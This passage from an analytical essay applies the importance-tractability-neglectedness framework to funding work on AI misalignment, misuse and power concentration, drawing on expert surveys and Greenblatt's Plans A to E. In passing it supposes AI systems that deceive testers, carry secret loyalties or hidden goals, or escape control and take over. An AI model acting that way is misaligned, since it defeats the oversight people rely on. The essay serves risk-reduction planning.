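One more person working on A removes 20 × 0.1 / (1,000 × 0.69), or about 0.003 percentage points of risk. One more person working on B removes 5 × 0.1 / (20 × 0.69), or about 0.036 percentage points. The shortcut slightly overstates the effect when few people are working on a risk, and the exact figure for B is about 0.035. One more person therefore removes about 12 times as much risk by working on B, even though A is four times as large, because A already has 50 times as many people working on it.

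B would lose its lead if it were more than about 12 times less tractable than A, meaning that doubling the effort on B would remove less than about 0.8% of it, compared with 10% of A. Cotton-Barratt thinks tractability usually varies less between problems than the other two factors do. If that holds for AI risks, such a large difference would be unusual.

However, even a twelvefold lead could be mistaken, because errors in the three factors multiply. If someone overestimates B's size and tractability, and underestimates the number of people working on it, each by a factor of 2.3, B will appear to have a twelvefold lead when the two are equal. None of these errors would be surprising for a risk that few people have studied. A twelvefold lead is about 2.2 points on the scales of 80,000 Hours, which regards a gap of three points or less as a close call.

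Even so, in a close call of this kind, a newcomer should choose B unless there is some reason to think that the errors favour B. Someone who ranked the risks by size would choose A whether 1,000 or 100,000 people worked on it.

The formula also gives absurd results for a nearly empty field, because the value of the next person grows without limit as N approaches zero, whatever the size of the risk. 80,000 Hours partly guards against this by assuming that at least $1 million goes to any problem unless a thorough search shows otherwise, since even obscure problems usually attract somebody. The same precaution makes sense for AI risks, because a count of only two people working on something has probably missed others.

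### The next person and the whole field

Most of the 1,000 people working on A haven't made a mistake, even though the next person should choose B. That person should choose B because so few people work on it, and it will become less attractive as more join. This table shows what happens if A stays at 1,000 people while B grows.

| People working on B | Percentage points the next person removes from B | Compared with the next person on A |
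|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.035 | about 12 times as much |
| 40 | 0.018 | about 6 times as much |
| 100 | 0.0072 | 2.5 times as much |
| 250 | 0.0029 | the same |
| 500 | 0.0014 | half as much |

After 230 newcomers have joined B, the next person would do as much good on A as on B. Economists call this having equal margins. If later newcomers all kept joining B, they would do less good than they could on A. To keep the margins equal, four should join A for every one who joins B.

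B's advantage is smaller for a large group than for the next person to join. If all 230 newcomers go to B, they remove about 1.8 percentage points of risk, compared with about 0.6 if they all go to A. Choosing B is three times as good for the group, rather than twelve times as it is for the next person, because the last people to join B achieve little more than they would have on A.

Cotton-Barratt uses "marginal priority" for how much the next person should prioritize a problem, and "absolute priority" for how much the world as a whole should prioritize it. He uses these terms to explain his statement that climate change is not a high priority, which he expects to sound controversial. He means only its marginal priority, which is lower because climate change already gets a lot of attention.

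A newcomer needs to know only what one more person would achieve on each risk today, but a planner dividing the whole field also needs to know how that would change after hundreds of people had moved. Like the town's mayor, the planner would divide people between two equally tractable risks in proportion to size, which puts 816 of the 1,020 people already at work on A and 204 on B. Moving 184 people from A to B would raise the risk from A by about 0.6 points and lower the risk from B by about 1.7, so the total risk would fall by about 1.1 points. Under logarithmic returns, the ideal number of people on a risk is proportional to its size times its tractability, so if A were twice as tractable as B, the ideal ratio would be eight to one instead of four to one.

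Specialists can't easily move between such different fields, so most of the adjustment has to come from newcomers. The ideal split is also much more speculative than the advice to the next person. Only 20 people have ever worked on B in the example, so nobody knows what the hundredth or the 250th would achieve there. The projects B needs might run out after 60 people, or the first 50 people might discover approaches that justify far more than 250. Critics of the framework would add that a newcomer joins a particular project rather than a risk, and that projects within B may differ more than A and B do. A funder who starts with B should therefore expect to re-estimate the margins as the field grows, rather than fix a target of 250 people.

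## The case for comparing projects instead of risks

A donation to reduce the risk of misalignment goes to a research team, a campaign for a new law or some other project, and how much risk it removes depends on what the recipients do with it. Some donors and researchers therefore want to skip ranking risks and compare projects directly, whichever risk each one addresses. They would fund the project that removes the most risk per extra dollar.

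They share the aim of the ITN framework's supporters but object that importance, tractability and neglectedness are features of problems, while a donor has to choose between solutions. A risk may score badly and still have one excellent project that nobody has funded, or score well when none of the projects now looking for money would achieve much.

### Estimating a project's effect directly

Someone who already knows how much good a project would do with an extra dollar doesn't need the three factors. The factors are worth estimating only when that is too hard to estimate directly, much as a car buyer relies on age and mileage when nobody can inspect the engine.

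The benefit of a project is sometimes fairly easy to estimate directly. Suppose a programme for very poor households produces $1,720 of benefit for every $1,000 spent, and a donor wants to compare it with economic research. Suppose all the world's economists cost $300 billion over 50 years, and their only achievement was to raise the chance of China's economic reforms by four percentage points. If the reforms were worth $14 trillion, the research produced $560 billion of benefit, or about $1,870 for every $1,000 spent. The donor can compare the two without knowing how large a problem poverty is or how many people work on it. But $1,870 is the average return over 50 years of research, and spending another $1,000 on economists now may produce much less.

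A similar estimate for an AI project might consider a $2 million legal fund for employees of AI companies who report hidden dangers. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an employee will learn of a danger that would otherwise lead to catastrophe, a 10% chance that the fund makes the difference to whether they report it, and a 20% chance that the report prevents the catastrophe. Multiplying these gives a reduction of 0.02 percentage points in the chance of catastrophe, or 0.01 points per million dollars. These probabilities are invented, and a real donor would have to argue for each. But employment lawyers might know something about how such a fund affects whether employees report dangers, whereas hardly anyone has a good basis for guessing what share of misalignment doubling the effort would remove.

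A direct estimate also doesn't have to assume diminishing returns. If engineers need $5 million to build a device that lets countries check each other's AI chips, the first $4 million may achieve nothing until they get the last million.

### Where quick ITN estimates go wrong

Quick estimates with the ITN formula work best for comparing narrow, similar problems, such as malaria and diabetes. AI risks are broad, hard to picture and unlike each other, so several mistakes are easy to make.

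Defining a problem more broadly can be enough to improve its score. Suppose a campaigner wants more money for preventing coups that use AI. They redefine the problem as making sure that people share power fairly forever, which would be a thousand times as valuable to solve. Hardly anyone works on that directly, so it looks as neglected as before. A common rule of thumb is that tractability rarely differs between problems by more than a hundredfold, so the campaigner lowers it by only a factor of a hundred. The problem now looks ten times as promising, although the next grant would still pay a lawyer to draft the same law.

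People also tend to overlook that an approach may be able to solve only part of a problem, however large it grows. Even unlimited technical research probably couldn't remove all the risk of AI systems escaping human control, since some developers might ignore the results. If research can address only a third of that risk, a donor should apply the tractability figure only to that third.

Neglectedness is easy to exaggerate too. People overlook funders they have never dealt with, or work that others did years ago. They may also compare spending on two problems in a single country, which gives the wrong ratio if people there care unusually strongly about one of them.

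The formula can still be useful despite these mistakes. A good check is to picture what doubling a field would involve. If 400 people work on a risk, this means asking what another 400 would do and how much the first 400's work over the past year was worth. If the answers differ greatly from the formula's result, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

### How much projects within a category differ

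An average over a category is a good guide to a project only if the projects in it are fairly alike. Suppose five misalignment projects would remove 12, 5, 2, 1 and 0 thousandths of a percentage point of risk per million dollars, and five misuse projects would remove 6, 2, 1, 1 and 0. The average is 4 for misalignment and 2 for misuse, so misalignment looks twice as good. But the best misuse project beats four of the five misalignment projects. If the best misalignment project already has all the money it can use, the next million should go to the best misuse project.

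Nobody has reliable figures like these for AI projects, but researchers have collected them for other dangers. In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), Tammy Tengs and her colleagues gathered published economic analyses of 587 measures to prevent early deaths in the United States. They adjusted the estimates to common definitions where they could, then compared the cost per year of life saved. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for injury prevention and $2.8 million for controls on toxic substances.

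The medians for medicine and toxic substances differed by a factor of almost 150, so a measure's category was quite informative. But measures within a category could differ even more. In a report for the National Center for Policy Analysis, a think tank, Tengs puts the cost of banning asbestos in brake blocks at about $29,000 per year of life saved, and the cost of banning it in automatic transmissions at more than $66 million. An official who rejected all controls on toxic substances because of their median cost would have missed the brake-block ban, which was cheaper than the median injury-prevention measure.

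In a follow-up, Tengs and John Graham of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis calculated what the same money could have achieved. They had national figures for 185 measures and asked experts how widely people were using each one. Together the measures cost about $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. Spending that money on the most cost-effective measures would have saved about 1.23 million years, more than twice as many. They found no relationship between how cost-effective a measure was and how widely people used it.

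Tengs also tried out some simpler rules on ten of the measures, with spending fixed at about $210 million a year.

| How to spend the money | Years of life saved each year |
|---|---|
| As people were already spending it | 7,645 |
| Measures that affect the most people first | 8,999 |
| Measures that save the most years of life first | 8,357 |
| Cheapest measures first | 8,367 |
| Most cost-effective measures first | 9,325 |

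The rule closest to ranking by size, which starts with the measures that affect the most people, came within 4% of the best result. Ten measures are too few to prove much, especially since heart transplants took more than half the money under every rule. Still, a crude rule can do well if the projects on the list happen to suit it.

Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, disputes the follow-up's results, including its claim that the same money could save 60,200 more lives a year. She found that the EPA had never put into effect 79 of the 90 environmental measures in the study. Tengs had said that the study assumed no use for only 20 of the 185 measures, so it must have treated at least 59 of those 79 as partly in use. If nobody was spending money on these measures, there was none to move to other uses. Tengs replied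 that, according to the experts, some measures might be in use without a regulation, but Heinzerling doubts that companies would adopt such expensive controls voluntarily. She also objects that the study ignored other benefits, such as preventing nonfatal illnesses.

This weakens the claim about doubling the years of life saved more than it weakens the finding that measures differ greatly. But those differences are partly due to error. Heinzerling points out that two analyses of the same control on arsenic from glass plants put its cost at $2.3 million and $51 million per year of life. A funder who picks the best-looking project from a long list will therefore often pick one with overestimated benefits.

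80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023) compares projects in health, education, climate and social policy. In the larger datasets, the top 2.5% of projects looked about 8 to 20 times as cost-effective as the average. The paper estimates that the true advantage of the best measurable projects is smaller, roughly 3 to 10 times the average. Including projects whose effects nobody can measure in advance might widen the gap by another factor of 2 to 10, though the paper gives little evidence for this. Most work on AI risks is research or advocacy, which these datasets largely leave out.

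The area can matter even more than the project. According to 80,000 Hours, the average health measure in poor countries gave people more years of healthy life for the money than the top 2.5% of British public health measures. In American social policy, the area and the project mattered about equally. Education programmes were on average four times as cost-effective as criminal justice programmes, and the best were about six times as cost-effective as the average education programme.

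So projects within one AI risk may differ more than the risks do, but these studies can't show that they do. A commenter on *Data on how much solutions differ in effectiveness* warns that differences between causes often come from speculative calculations about the value of the future that studies of individual programmes don't need. For somebody who thinks AI takeover is a thousand times worse than every other risk, choosing the risk matters most, however much the projects vary.

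### Projects that affect several risks

Ranking risks first also makes it hard to value a project that affects more than one. Legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, for example, would help with misalignment, misuse and power concentration. An employee might reveal that a system deceived its testers, that managers had weakened the safeguards against biological weapons, or that an executive was secretly training a system to obey only him. A donor who files this protection under one risk will count only part of its benefit.

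The following table compares three projects that each cost a million dollars. The figures are invented and given in thousandths of a percentage point, and the catastrophes are assumed to be equally bad. For changes this small, adding up the effects on the three risks is accurate enough.

| Project | Fall in misalignment risk | Fall in misuse risk | Fall in power concentration risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
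| Alignment research | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Whistleblower protection | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Open release of a powerful AI system | 0 | −3 | 4 | 1 |

Whistleblower protection does the most good overall, but a donor who looks only at misalignment would choose alignment research, and one who looks only at power concentration would choose the open release.

A verified slowdown, in which countries agree to develop AI more slowly and inspect each other's data centres, could also reduce all three risks. Researchers would have more time to work on alignment, governments would have more time to prepare for misuse, and no company or country could easily race ahead of the others. But it could increase power concentration if the inspectors, or the few developers allowed to continue, gained too much control. Its value depends heavily on the terms of the agreement, so "slowdown" may be too broad a category.

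A project can do harm even when work in its area does good on average. In one dataset that 80,000 Hours examined, about 19% of roughly 370 American social programmes left people worse off. A donor who knew only that the average programme was beneficial could easily have funded a harmful one.

Some people think most work against power concentration would do more harm than good, because it would spread AI technology that can be used for both good and harm and that nobody can adequately defend against. For example, releasing a powerful system for anyone to download makes it harder for one company to dominate, but it also gives the system to terrorists. They add that many companies, universities and governments are already spreading the technology as fast as they can, so people worried about risk have little reason to help.

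This objection is strong against open releases but weak against much other work on power concentration, such as whistleblower protection, laws that stop one official from commanding an army of machines, and tests for secret loyalties in AI systems. These projects can fail or backfire in other ways, but they don't give anyone a more powerful system. The objection therefore counts against particular projects, and using it to lower the score of the whole risk would penalise the safer ones too.

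### Why people still plan by risk

A donor can switch projects every year, but a student may need five years of training, and the projects they will join may not exist yet. So the student has to choose a field first, partly by what suits them. Similarly, a foundation that wants to judge grants on biological misuse has to hire people who understand biology, and they will be much less useful for judging alignment research. But these specialists get to know the researchers in their field and can notice gaps that no applicant has offered to fill.

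Project estimates for AI also rest on guesses. The analysts who studied arsenic disagreed twentyfold even with data on cancer, and nobody has data on AI takeovers. If each of the three probabilities in the legal fund example is three times too high, the estimate is 27 times too high. Errors in ITN estimates also multiply, so multiplying errors alone are no reason to prefer ranking risks. But an average over many projects cancels out some of the errors, and a hopeful applicant can't inflate it as easily as an estimate for their own project.

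Comparing projects still requires estimating how large the risks are. The legal fund example starts from a 1% chance that an employee discovers a danger leading to catastrophe, which is already a judgement about the size of a risk. Comparisons are most reliable between projects on the same risk, because an error in the estimated size of that risk affects both projects' estimates equally and usually doesn't change which project looks better. If the projects address different risks, such an error can decide the result.

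### When to compare risks and when to compare projects

*Doing Prioritization Better* distinguishes between comparing causes, comparing projects within one cause, and comparing projects from different causes. People in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, often combine the first two. *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation* describes how they use the three factors to find promising causes, then estimate the cost-effectiveness of projects within those causes. This saves a lot of work, but it means they don't examine projects in causes that scored badly, even excellent ones.

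Comparing risks makes sense for someone choosing a field to study, or for a foundation deciding which specialists to hire. Once they have that expertise, they will usually learn more by comparing projects within the field. Comparing projects across risks is harder, but a donor who can fund anything has to do it in some form. Davis observes in *Introducing Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause Prioritization Series* that people often divide money between causes by intuition or theoretical arguments, so even a rough comparison of actual projects might be an improvement.

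Many donors give to funds that choose the projects for them. The research organisation Rethink Priorities rates such funds by the marginal cost-effectiveness of the projects they support. A donor interested in AI risks could similarly ask each fund what it would pay for with another million dollars. It would be worth asking at least one fund that works on a lower-ranked risk, in case it has an unusually good unfunded project.

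## How much AI risks differ in tractability

The next million dollars may be better spent on a smaller risk than on a larger one if the smaller risk is much easier to reduce. How often that happens depends on how much AI risks differ in tractability. If doubling the effort on any AI risk removed about a tenth of it, tractability would not affect how the risks rank.

### Why most problems may fall within a hundredfold range

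The rule of thumb that tractability rarely differs by more than a hundredfold between problems comes from an argument that assumes logarithmic returns to effort. The baseline is a problem for which doubling the effort would solve an expected 10%.

If a problem were ten times less tractable than the 10% baseline, doubling the effort would solve only 1% of it. Solving 10% would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the effort. Most solvable problems are probably easier than this. With a thousand times the resources, humanity would surely have a better than 10% chance of settling the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, or of starting a colony on Mars. If a problem were ten times more tractable than the baseline, a single doubling would solve it completely. Donors rarely find such a problem that is also important and neglected. Most of the problems they would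 seriously consider should therefore lie between 1% and 100% per doubling, a hundredfold range.

The 80,000 Hours scoring scales allow for more variation, but tractability still has the narrowest range. Its scale spans a factor of about 10,000, compared with a million for neglectedness and 100 million for scale.

Some problems fall outside the hundredfold range. Nobody researches teleportation, partly because the laws of physics may forbid it. Even if they don't, nobody knows how to approach it, so doubling the number of researchers would achieve little. A physicist who wanted to help would do better to study something else and hope that it led to a new theory. Aligning superintelligence may be similar. If Scher and colleagues are right that a halt is the only acceptable mitigation, doubling alignment research might remove less than 1% of the risk, and the tractability of misalignment would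 depend almost entirely on the prospects for a halt.

Returns may also fail to be logarithmic. When clearing a pile of rubbish from a back yard, the last load costs about as much to remove as the first. The value of a donation then depends on what share of the pile each dollar removes, regardless of how many people are already at work. Auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties might be like this for a while, since a second team can check about as many systems as the first. By contrast, in a campaign for an international treaty, the next doubling of effort may achieve almost nothing, even though five more would succeed.

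Deadlines also make the argument harder to apply to AI risks. It relies on what a thousandfold increase in effort would achieve, but a field that starts with a few hundred people can't grow a thousandfold in five years. If the danger arrives before the later doublings in effort, the field won't have made the progress they would have brought.

### How often tractability could change the order

Tractability may still matter when choosing among the main AI risks, even though size and crowding can vary by more than a hundredfold, because the sizes of these risks may differ much less than that. In the survey described below, experts put the chance of catastrophe from each of five prominent risks between about 17% and 22%, so the most likely is only 1.3 times as likely as the least likely.

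Suppose risk A is larger than risk B, the two are equally crowded, and nobody knows how tractable either is. Doubling the effort on either risk could reduce it by anywhere from 1% to 100%, with the probability spread evenly on a log scale, so that a reduction of 1% to 10% is as likely as one of 10% to 100%. The table shows how often B would be the better choice.

| Size of A compared with B | Chance that extra effort removes more risk from B |
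|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 1.3 times as large | about 44% |
| 4 times as large | about 24% |
| 10 times as large | about 13% |
| 100 times as large | 0% |

A donor who can't learn more should still choose A. But if A is only 1.3 times as large, choosing it is barely better than choosing at random, and even rough evidence about tractability would be useful. If A is a hundred times as large, no difference in tractability within the range can make B the better choice.

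People who disagree about how bad AI takeover would be will also disagree about how much tractability matters. Someone who thinks takeover is a thousand times worse than a biological attack that kills a million people can mostly ignore differences in tractability between the two, unless work on preventing takeover is nearly hopeless. Differences in tractability matter more to someone choosing between takeover and a permanent dictatorship who thinks the dictatorship would be almost as bad.

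### What 272 experts expected mitigations to achieve

Saeri and colleagues offer the broadest evidence on how far effort would reduce different AI risks. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and used the Delphi method, in which participants answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

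For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the global collapse of democracy. As MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* shows, the question was about harm from one named risk at a time. A catastrophe with two causes could therefore count under both.

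They answered once assuming business as usual and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective mitigations. The table gives the average estimates for five of the risks.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations | Fall in percentage points | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10 | about 45% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 | about 45% |
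| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 7 | about 40% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 8 | about 45% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 10 | about 60% |

The starting figure for misalignment comes from adding the 8-point fall to the 9% that remained. Because of rounding, the falls don't always match the other columns exactly.

These categories differ from the three risks defined at the start. Weapons and cyberattacks are closest to misuse. Dangerous capabilities include deception and weapons design, which could cause mass harm through either misuse or misalignment. Power centralization is broader than extreme power concentration and also includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits. Competitive dynamics refers to developers or states releasing unsafe systems as they race each other, so it is as much a cause of the other risks as a separate risk.

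The five risks rank differently by size than by how many points mitigations remove. Competitive dynamics is the smallest risk but ties for the largest reduction, while power centralization drops from third by size to last by reduction. A planner who could apply the whole package of mitigations to only one risk, at the same cost for each, would therefore do slightly better by choosing based on reduction rather than size.

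The gain would be small, though, because mitigations reduce every risk on the list by 7 to 10 points. The order by size is also uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for power centralization (12.1% to 24.8%) includes the central estimates for the other four risks. If tractability differs this little, crowding will usually matter more than size or tractability in choosing among these risks.

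The average severity rating fell by a similar amount for all 24 risks, between 0.36 and 0.53 points on a five-point scale. The largest fall was about one and a half times the smallest, which is far less than a hundredfold difference.

### Why the survey doesn't settle the question

The similar reductions may reflect how people answer such a survey more than they reflect the risks themselves. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. An expert with no particular policy in mind might simply lower their first figure by a bit less than half. If most experts did that, all the risks would look about equally tractable even if they weren't.

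The larger risks could also fall by more points. If mitigations removed 45% of every risk, the five falls would be about 9.7, 9.5, 8.1, 7.7 and 7.5 points, in the order of the table. The experts' figures for the first four risks are close to these, so the sizes of those risks account for most of the differences between their falls. The fall for competitive dynamics is about two points larger than a 45% cut would produce. Races may be unusually tractable, or the gap could be noise.

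Saeri and colleagues add that mitigations may already be under way for some of the risks with the biggest reductions, which could also explain part of the pattern. They didn't ask how tractable each risk is or which measures would work, and they suggest a separate survey on mitigations.

Even if the averages were exactly right, they would estimate the effect of a whole package of mitigations, not of the next million dollars. Suppose the package against each of two risks means raising the number of people working on it to 3,200. If 50 people now work on the first risk and 800 on the second, the package takes six doublings for the first and two for the second. If it removes 40% of each risk, each doubling removes about 7% of the first and 20% of the second (assuming logarithmic returns). The second risk is therefore three times as tractable, even though the two would look the same in a survey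 like this one. But 16 times as many people already work on the second, so the next person would still remove about five times as much risk by working on the first. A donor needs to know how much effort the package contains, which the survey didn't specify.

The size estimates are also uncertain. The experts know about AI risks, but Saeri and colleagues didn't select them for their forecasting record. In forecasting tournaments that used a stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths, estimates of the probability by 2030 were only 0.01% to 0.35%. If the experts overstated every figure by the same factor, correcting the figures would leave the shares in the last column unchanged but make the falls in percentage points smaller.

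The category of catastrophe also includes everything from a million deaths to human extinction, and Saeri and colleagues concede that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The similar probabilities therefore don't show that the risks are similar in total size. They also cover only the period up to 2030, which leaves out any later takeover or dictatorship.

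### How much political will changes the risk of takeover

Opinions differ widely about how tractable misalignment is. An older 80,000 Hours profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, called the problem moderately tractable but added that assessments "vary enormously". Some experts in the 2025 survey doubted that current approaches would make much difference. One expected them to reduce the risk by a relatively small amount, and another pointed out that nobody has a unified theory of how AI systems come to have goals. Others thought AI systems had no real goals to worry about.

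Part of the disagreement may come from different assumptions about who will cooperate. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes plans for five levels of political will, from a world where governments would slow AI development for safety to one where almost nobody would give up anything for it.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | Take ten years, with heavy investment in safety and slow, controlled progress in AI |
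| B | The US government | Secure one to three years for focused safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | Spend its lead of two to nine months on misalignment |
| D | A small team inside a company | Reduce the risk with a limited share of the company's computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Try to increase political will |

Greenblatt estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. On these figures, people who agree on all the technical questions can still see misalignment as fairly tractable or nearly hopeless, depending on whether they expect governments to cooperate.

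Greenblatt recommends putting most effort into Plans C and D, rather than working towards Plan A, where the risk is lowest, or concentrating on Plan E, where it is highest. He considers how likely each situation is as well as how dangerous it would be, and he stresses that the staff and leaders of AI companies play a critical role. In Plans C and D, the company has to get enough done to hand further work over to AI systems with some hope that the handover is safe. Under Plan C this would happen fast, and perhaps rather roughly.

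An example with partly invented numbers shows how this can favour the middle. *The current bottleneck is political will not research*, discussed below, gives Greenblatt's estimate of the takeover risk in Plan D as about 45%. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the world ends up in Plan D and a 5% chance that it ends up in Plan A. Research that removes a tenth of the takeover risk in Plan D would lower the overall risk by 1.8 percentage points (40% × 4.5). Research that removes a tenth of the 7% risk in Plan A would lower it by 0.035 points (5% × 0.7). The first reduction is about 50 times as large, because Plan D is both more likely and more dangerous.

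Total risk is highest in Plan E, but technical work can reduce it the least there because hardly anyone inside the companies would use the research. A finding that removes a tenth of the risk in Plan D might remove almost none of it in Plan E. Plan E therefore concentrates on political will.

*The current bottleneck is political will not research* draws a different conclusion from the same estimates. It describes Plan D as roughly today's world, in which perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to put safety measures in place. Moving from Plan D to Plan A would cut the risk by 84%, from about 45% to about 7%. The post argues that most of the best practices are already known, but companies under competitive pressure don't adopt them, so somebody has to enforce them. More political will would also give researchers time to apply technical work that companies would otherwise skip.

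The 84% cut shows the value of political will, but not how hard it is to create. Under the invented probabilities above, raising the chance of Plan A by one percentage point at the expense of Plan D would lower the overall risk by 0.38 points. A campaign would have to raise that chance by nearly five points to match research that removes a tenth of the risk in Plan D. Whether a donor should follow Greenblatt or the post depends on which of these is easier to achieve with the same money. Someone with good access to officials in Washington and Beijing might reasonably answer differently from an engineer at an AI company.

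The 38-point gap may also overstate what a campaign can achieve. Governments might agree to a slowdown only after a frightening accident has made everyone more careful. Some of the lower risk under Plan A would then come from the accident rather than the agreement. The slowdown also has to go well. Ten years of delay could help less than five if researchers spent the time working on systems too unlike the later ones, and a deal that collapsed after both sides had stockpiled huge numbers of chips could leave the world racing faster than before.

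Kokotajlo's proposed slowdown is also called Plan A. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States and China would ban rapid, automated improvement of AI systems and verify that both were complying. Kokotajlo's estimates of the danger with and without the deal imply a drop about as large as Greenblatt's. But *Introducing Plan A* says the plan depends entirely on a joint regulatory regime with China, and in its scenario a wise president proposes one after several alarming incidents. Advocates in one country can influence only some of these conditions.

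### For and against the tractability of misuse

The best reason to think misuse is tractable is that a few companies make the most capable AI systems. Saeri and colleagues point out that a single system can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons development, so a safeguard built into it can reduce several risks at once. A developer can block dangerous requests, check the system's answers before users see them, and stop thieves from copying its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). By comparison, a hospital or power company that tries to defend itself once an attacker has a powerful system may be too late or too small to prevent the worst harm.

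These safeguards cost money and can make a product less useful, while most of the benefit goes to people who aren't customers. A developer that spends heavily on them may fall behind one that doesn't. So a technical fix that works well in a laboratory may remove little risk until a law or an insurer requires companies to use it. How much a donor can reduce the risk of misuse therefore depends partly on regulation.

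Attackers also adapt and can move to systems with weaker safeguards. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an online summary of the Delphi study, includes one expert's view that cyberattacks will always be part of AI-related risk. It adds that if one country regulates dangerous capabilities and others don't, the whole world may still be exposed. As the cost of training powerful systems falls, more groups will be able to build their own without safeguards.

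Early work on misuse could therefore be much more productive than later work. Persuading the few leading developers to adopt good safeguards might remove a large share of the risk with fairly little effort, whereas dealing with every other developer in the world would be far harder. The fall from 21% to 12% is consistent with this, since it is large but still leaves more than half the risk. However, the survey doesn't show how much of the fall came from the leading developers.

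Stricter controls could also make it easier for one group to seize power. Hadshar acknowledges that catastrophic misuse would be much less likely if only one group had access to dangerous capabilities, but that group would be in an excellent position to take over. She thinks regulation, technical progress and better security could manage misuse without limiting access to one group, but measures that spread control over AI more widely have to be compatible with keeping weapons away from terrorists.

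### For and against the tractability of power concentration

Power concentration had the smallest reduction of the five risks in the survey, both in points and as a proportion. One expert quoted on the MIT page called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often the ones best placed to profit from it. Technical measures alone would probably not reverse this. MIT suggests that competition policy and labour protections may also be necessary, and these are outside the control of the companies' safety teams.

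Hadshar is more hopeful, though she doesn't claim to know how tractable the problem is. Almost everyone has an interest in preventing extreme concentration of power, including most people who are powerful today, since they could lose everything to a rival. Campaigners therefore have far more potential allies than they would in an ordinary dispute over redistribution.

She also lists measures that people could start on now. Developers could train AI systems to obey the law, and outsiders could test whether the written rules for a system's behaviour forbid helping with a coup. Better internal security would make it harder for a company insider to give a system a secret loyalty. Contracts between AI companies and governments could prevent either side from gaining too much influence, and legislatures and auditors could get access to the most capable systems even when the public can't. She considers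 some of the technical measures, including audits and internal security, quite tractable.

None of these measures would directly stop AI from replacing workers or a leading developer from using AI to pull further ahead. Hadshar warns that these forces, if strong enough, could overwhelm every measure on her list. In the extreme case, one developer has sole access to systems far beyond anyone else's and can do more or less what it likes. Shared interests may not help much either if people can't see what is happening. AI companies may keep their progress secret, events may move too fast for anyone to follow, and citizens may rely on AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them.

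Unlike a vaccine, a safeguard against power concentration restrains people who may be able to remove it. For example, a president who controls the army's AI systems could order changes to the rules that keep those systems loyal to the constitution. So work on this risk should probably get less credit for a rule that one official can cancel than for a safeguard that several independent institutions would have to dismantle.

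Some work to prevent a coup could make one more likely. Government oversight makes it harder for a company's executives to seize power, but may make it easier for officials. Public warnings about coups could convince ambitious people that their rivals are already planning one, and lead them to try to strike first. Hadshar recommends measures that would be little use to someone seeking power, and prefers audits and transparency to detailed studies of how a coup might work. Alignment audits would also help against AI takeover, since a model's hidden goal is dangerous whether a person put it there or it arose by accident in training.

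## What would happen without the extra effort

A large risk that is easy to reduce can still be a poor choice for the next donor if somebody else is about to reduce it. Suppose a $5 million project would lower the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 9%. Without it, other people would lower the chance to 9.2% in time to matter. The project therefore lowers the chance by only an extra 0.2 percentage points, and each point costs $25 million rather than $5 million. Another $5 million project that lowers the chance by 0.4 points would do twice as much good if nobody else would have achieved any of that reduction.

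A project can have the same value if it only gets the work done sooner. Suppose others would do the whole job two years later, and the point of risk is spread evenly over the next ten years. The project then protects people for two extra years out of ten, which is again worth 0.2 points. But if all the risk falls within those two years, the project is worth the full point, even though others would eventually have done the same work.

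Donors rarely know what others will do, so they have to weigh the possibilities. If there is a 50% chance that others would remove 0.8 points in time and a 50% chance that they would do nothing, the project adds 0.6 points on average.

A risk can fall without a donor's help if someone else does the work or funds it, if developers fix a problem because it hurts their products, or if governments and the public respond once they see harm. How much a donor can rely on each of these depends on whether the risk is misalignment, misuse or power concentration.

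### Replacement workers and donors

Someone who takes a job usually displaces the runner-up. Suppose the person hired would remove 10 units of risk a year and the runner-up would have removed 8. Taking the job reduces risk by an extra 2 units, plus whatever the runner-up removes elsewhere. If the runner-up joins another team working on AI risks and removes 5 units there, the total gain is 7. If the runner-up goes to work for a bank, the gain is only 2. If the employer had no other suitable candidate and would have left the post empty, the gain is 10.

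Donations can displace each other in the same way. If a large foundation would have filled a project's funding gap, a small donor's gift frees the foundation's money for something else. The gift then does as much good as the foundation does with that money. That may still be a lot, but it depends more on the foundation's next grant than on the project the donor picked.

Misalignment researchers at large AI companies are probably fairly replaceable, since many people want those jobs and the companies can pay well. The companies can also hire ordinary security professionals, though they may not think to defend against the company's own AI or executives. Governments already employ specialists in biological and computer security, who could do some of the work on misuse. Far fewer people and funders work on power concentration, so a job in that field is more likely to stay unfilled if a good candidate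 turns it down.

### What developers would fix for commercial reasons

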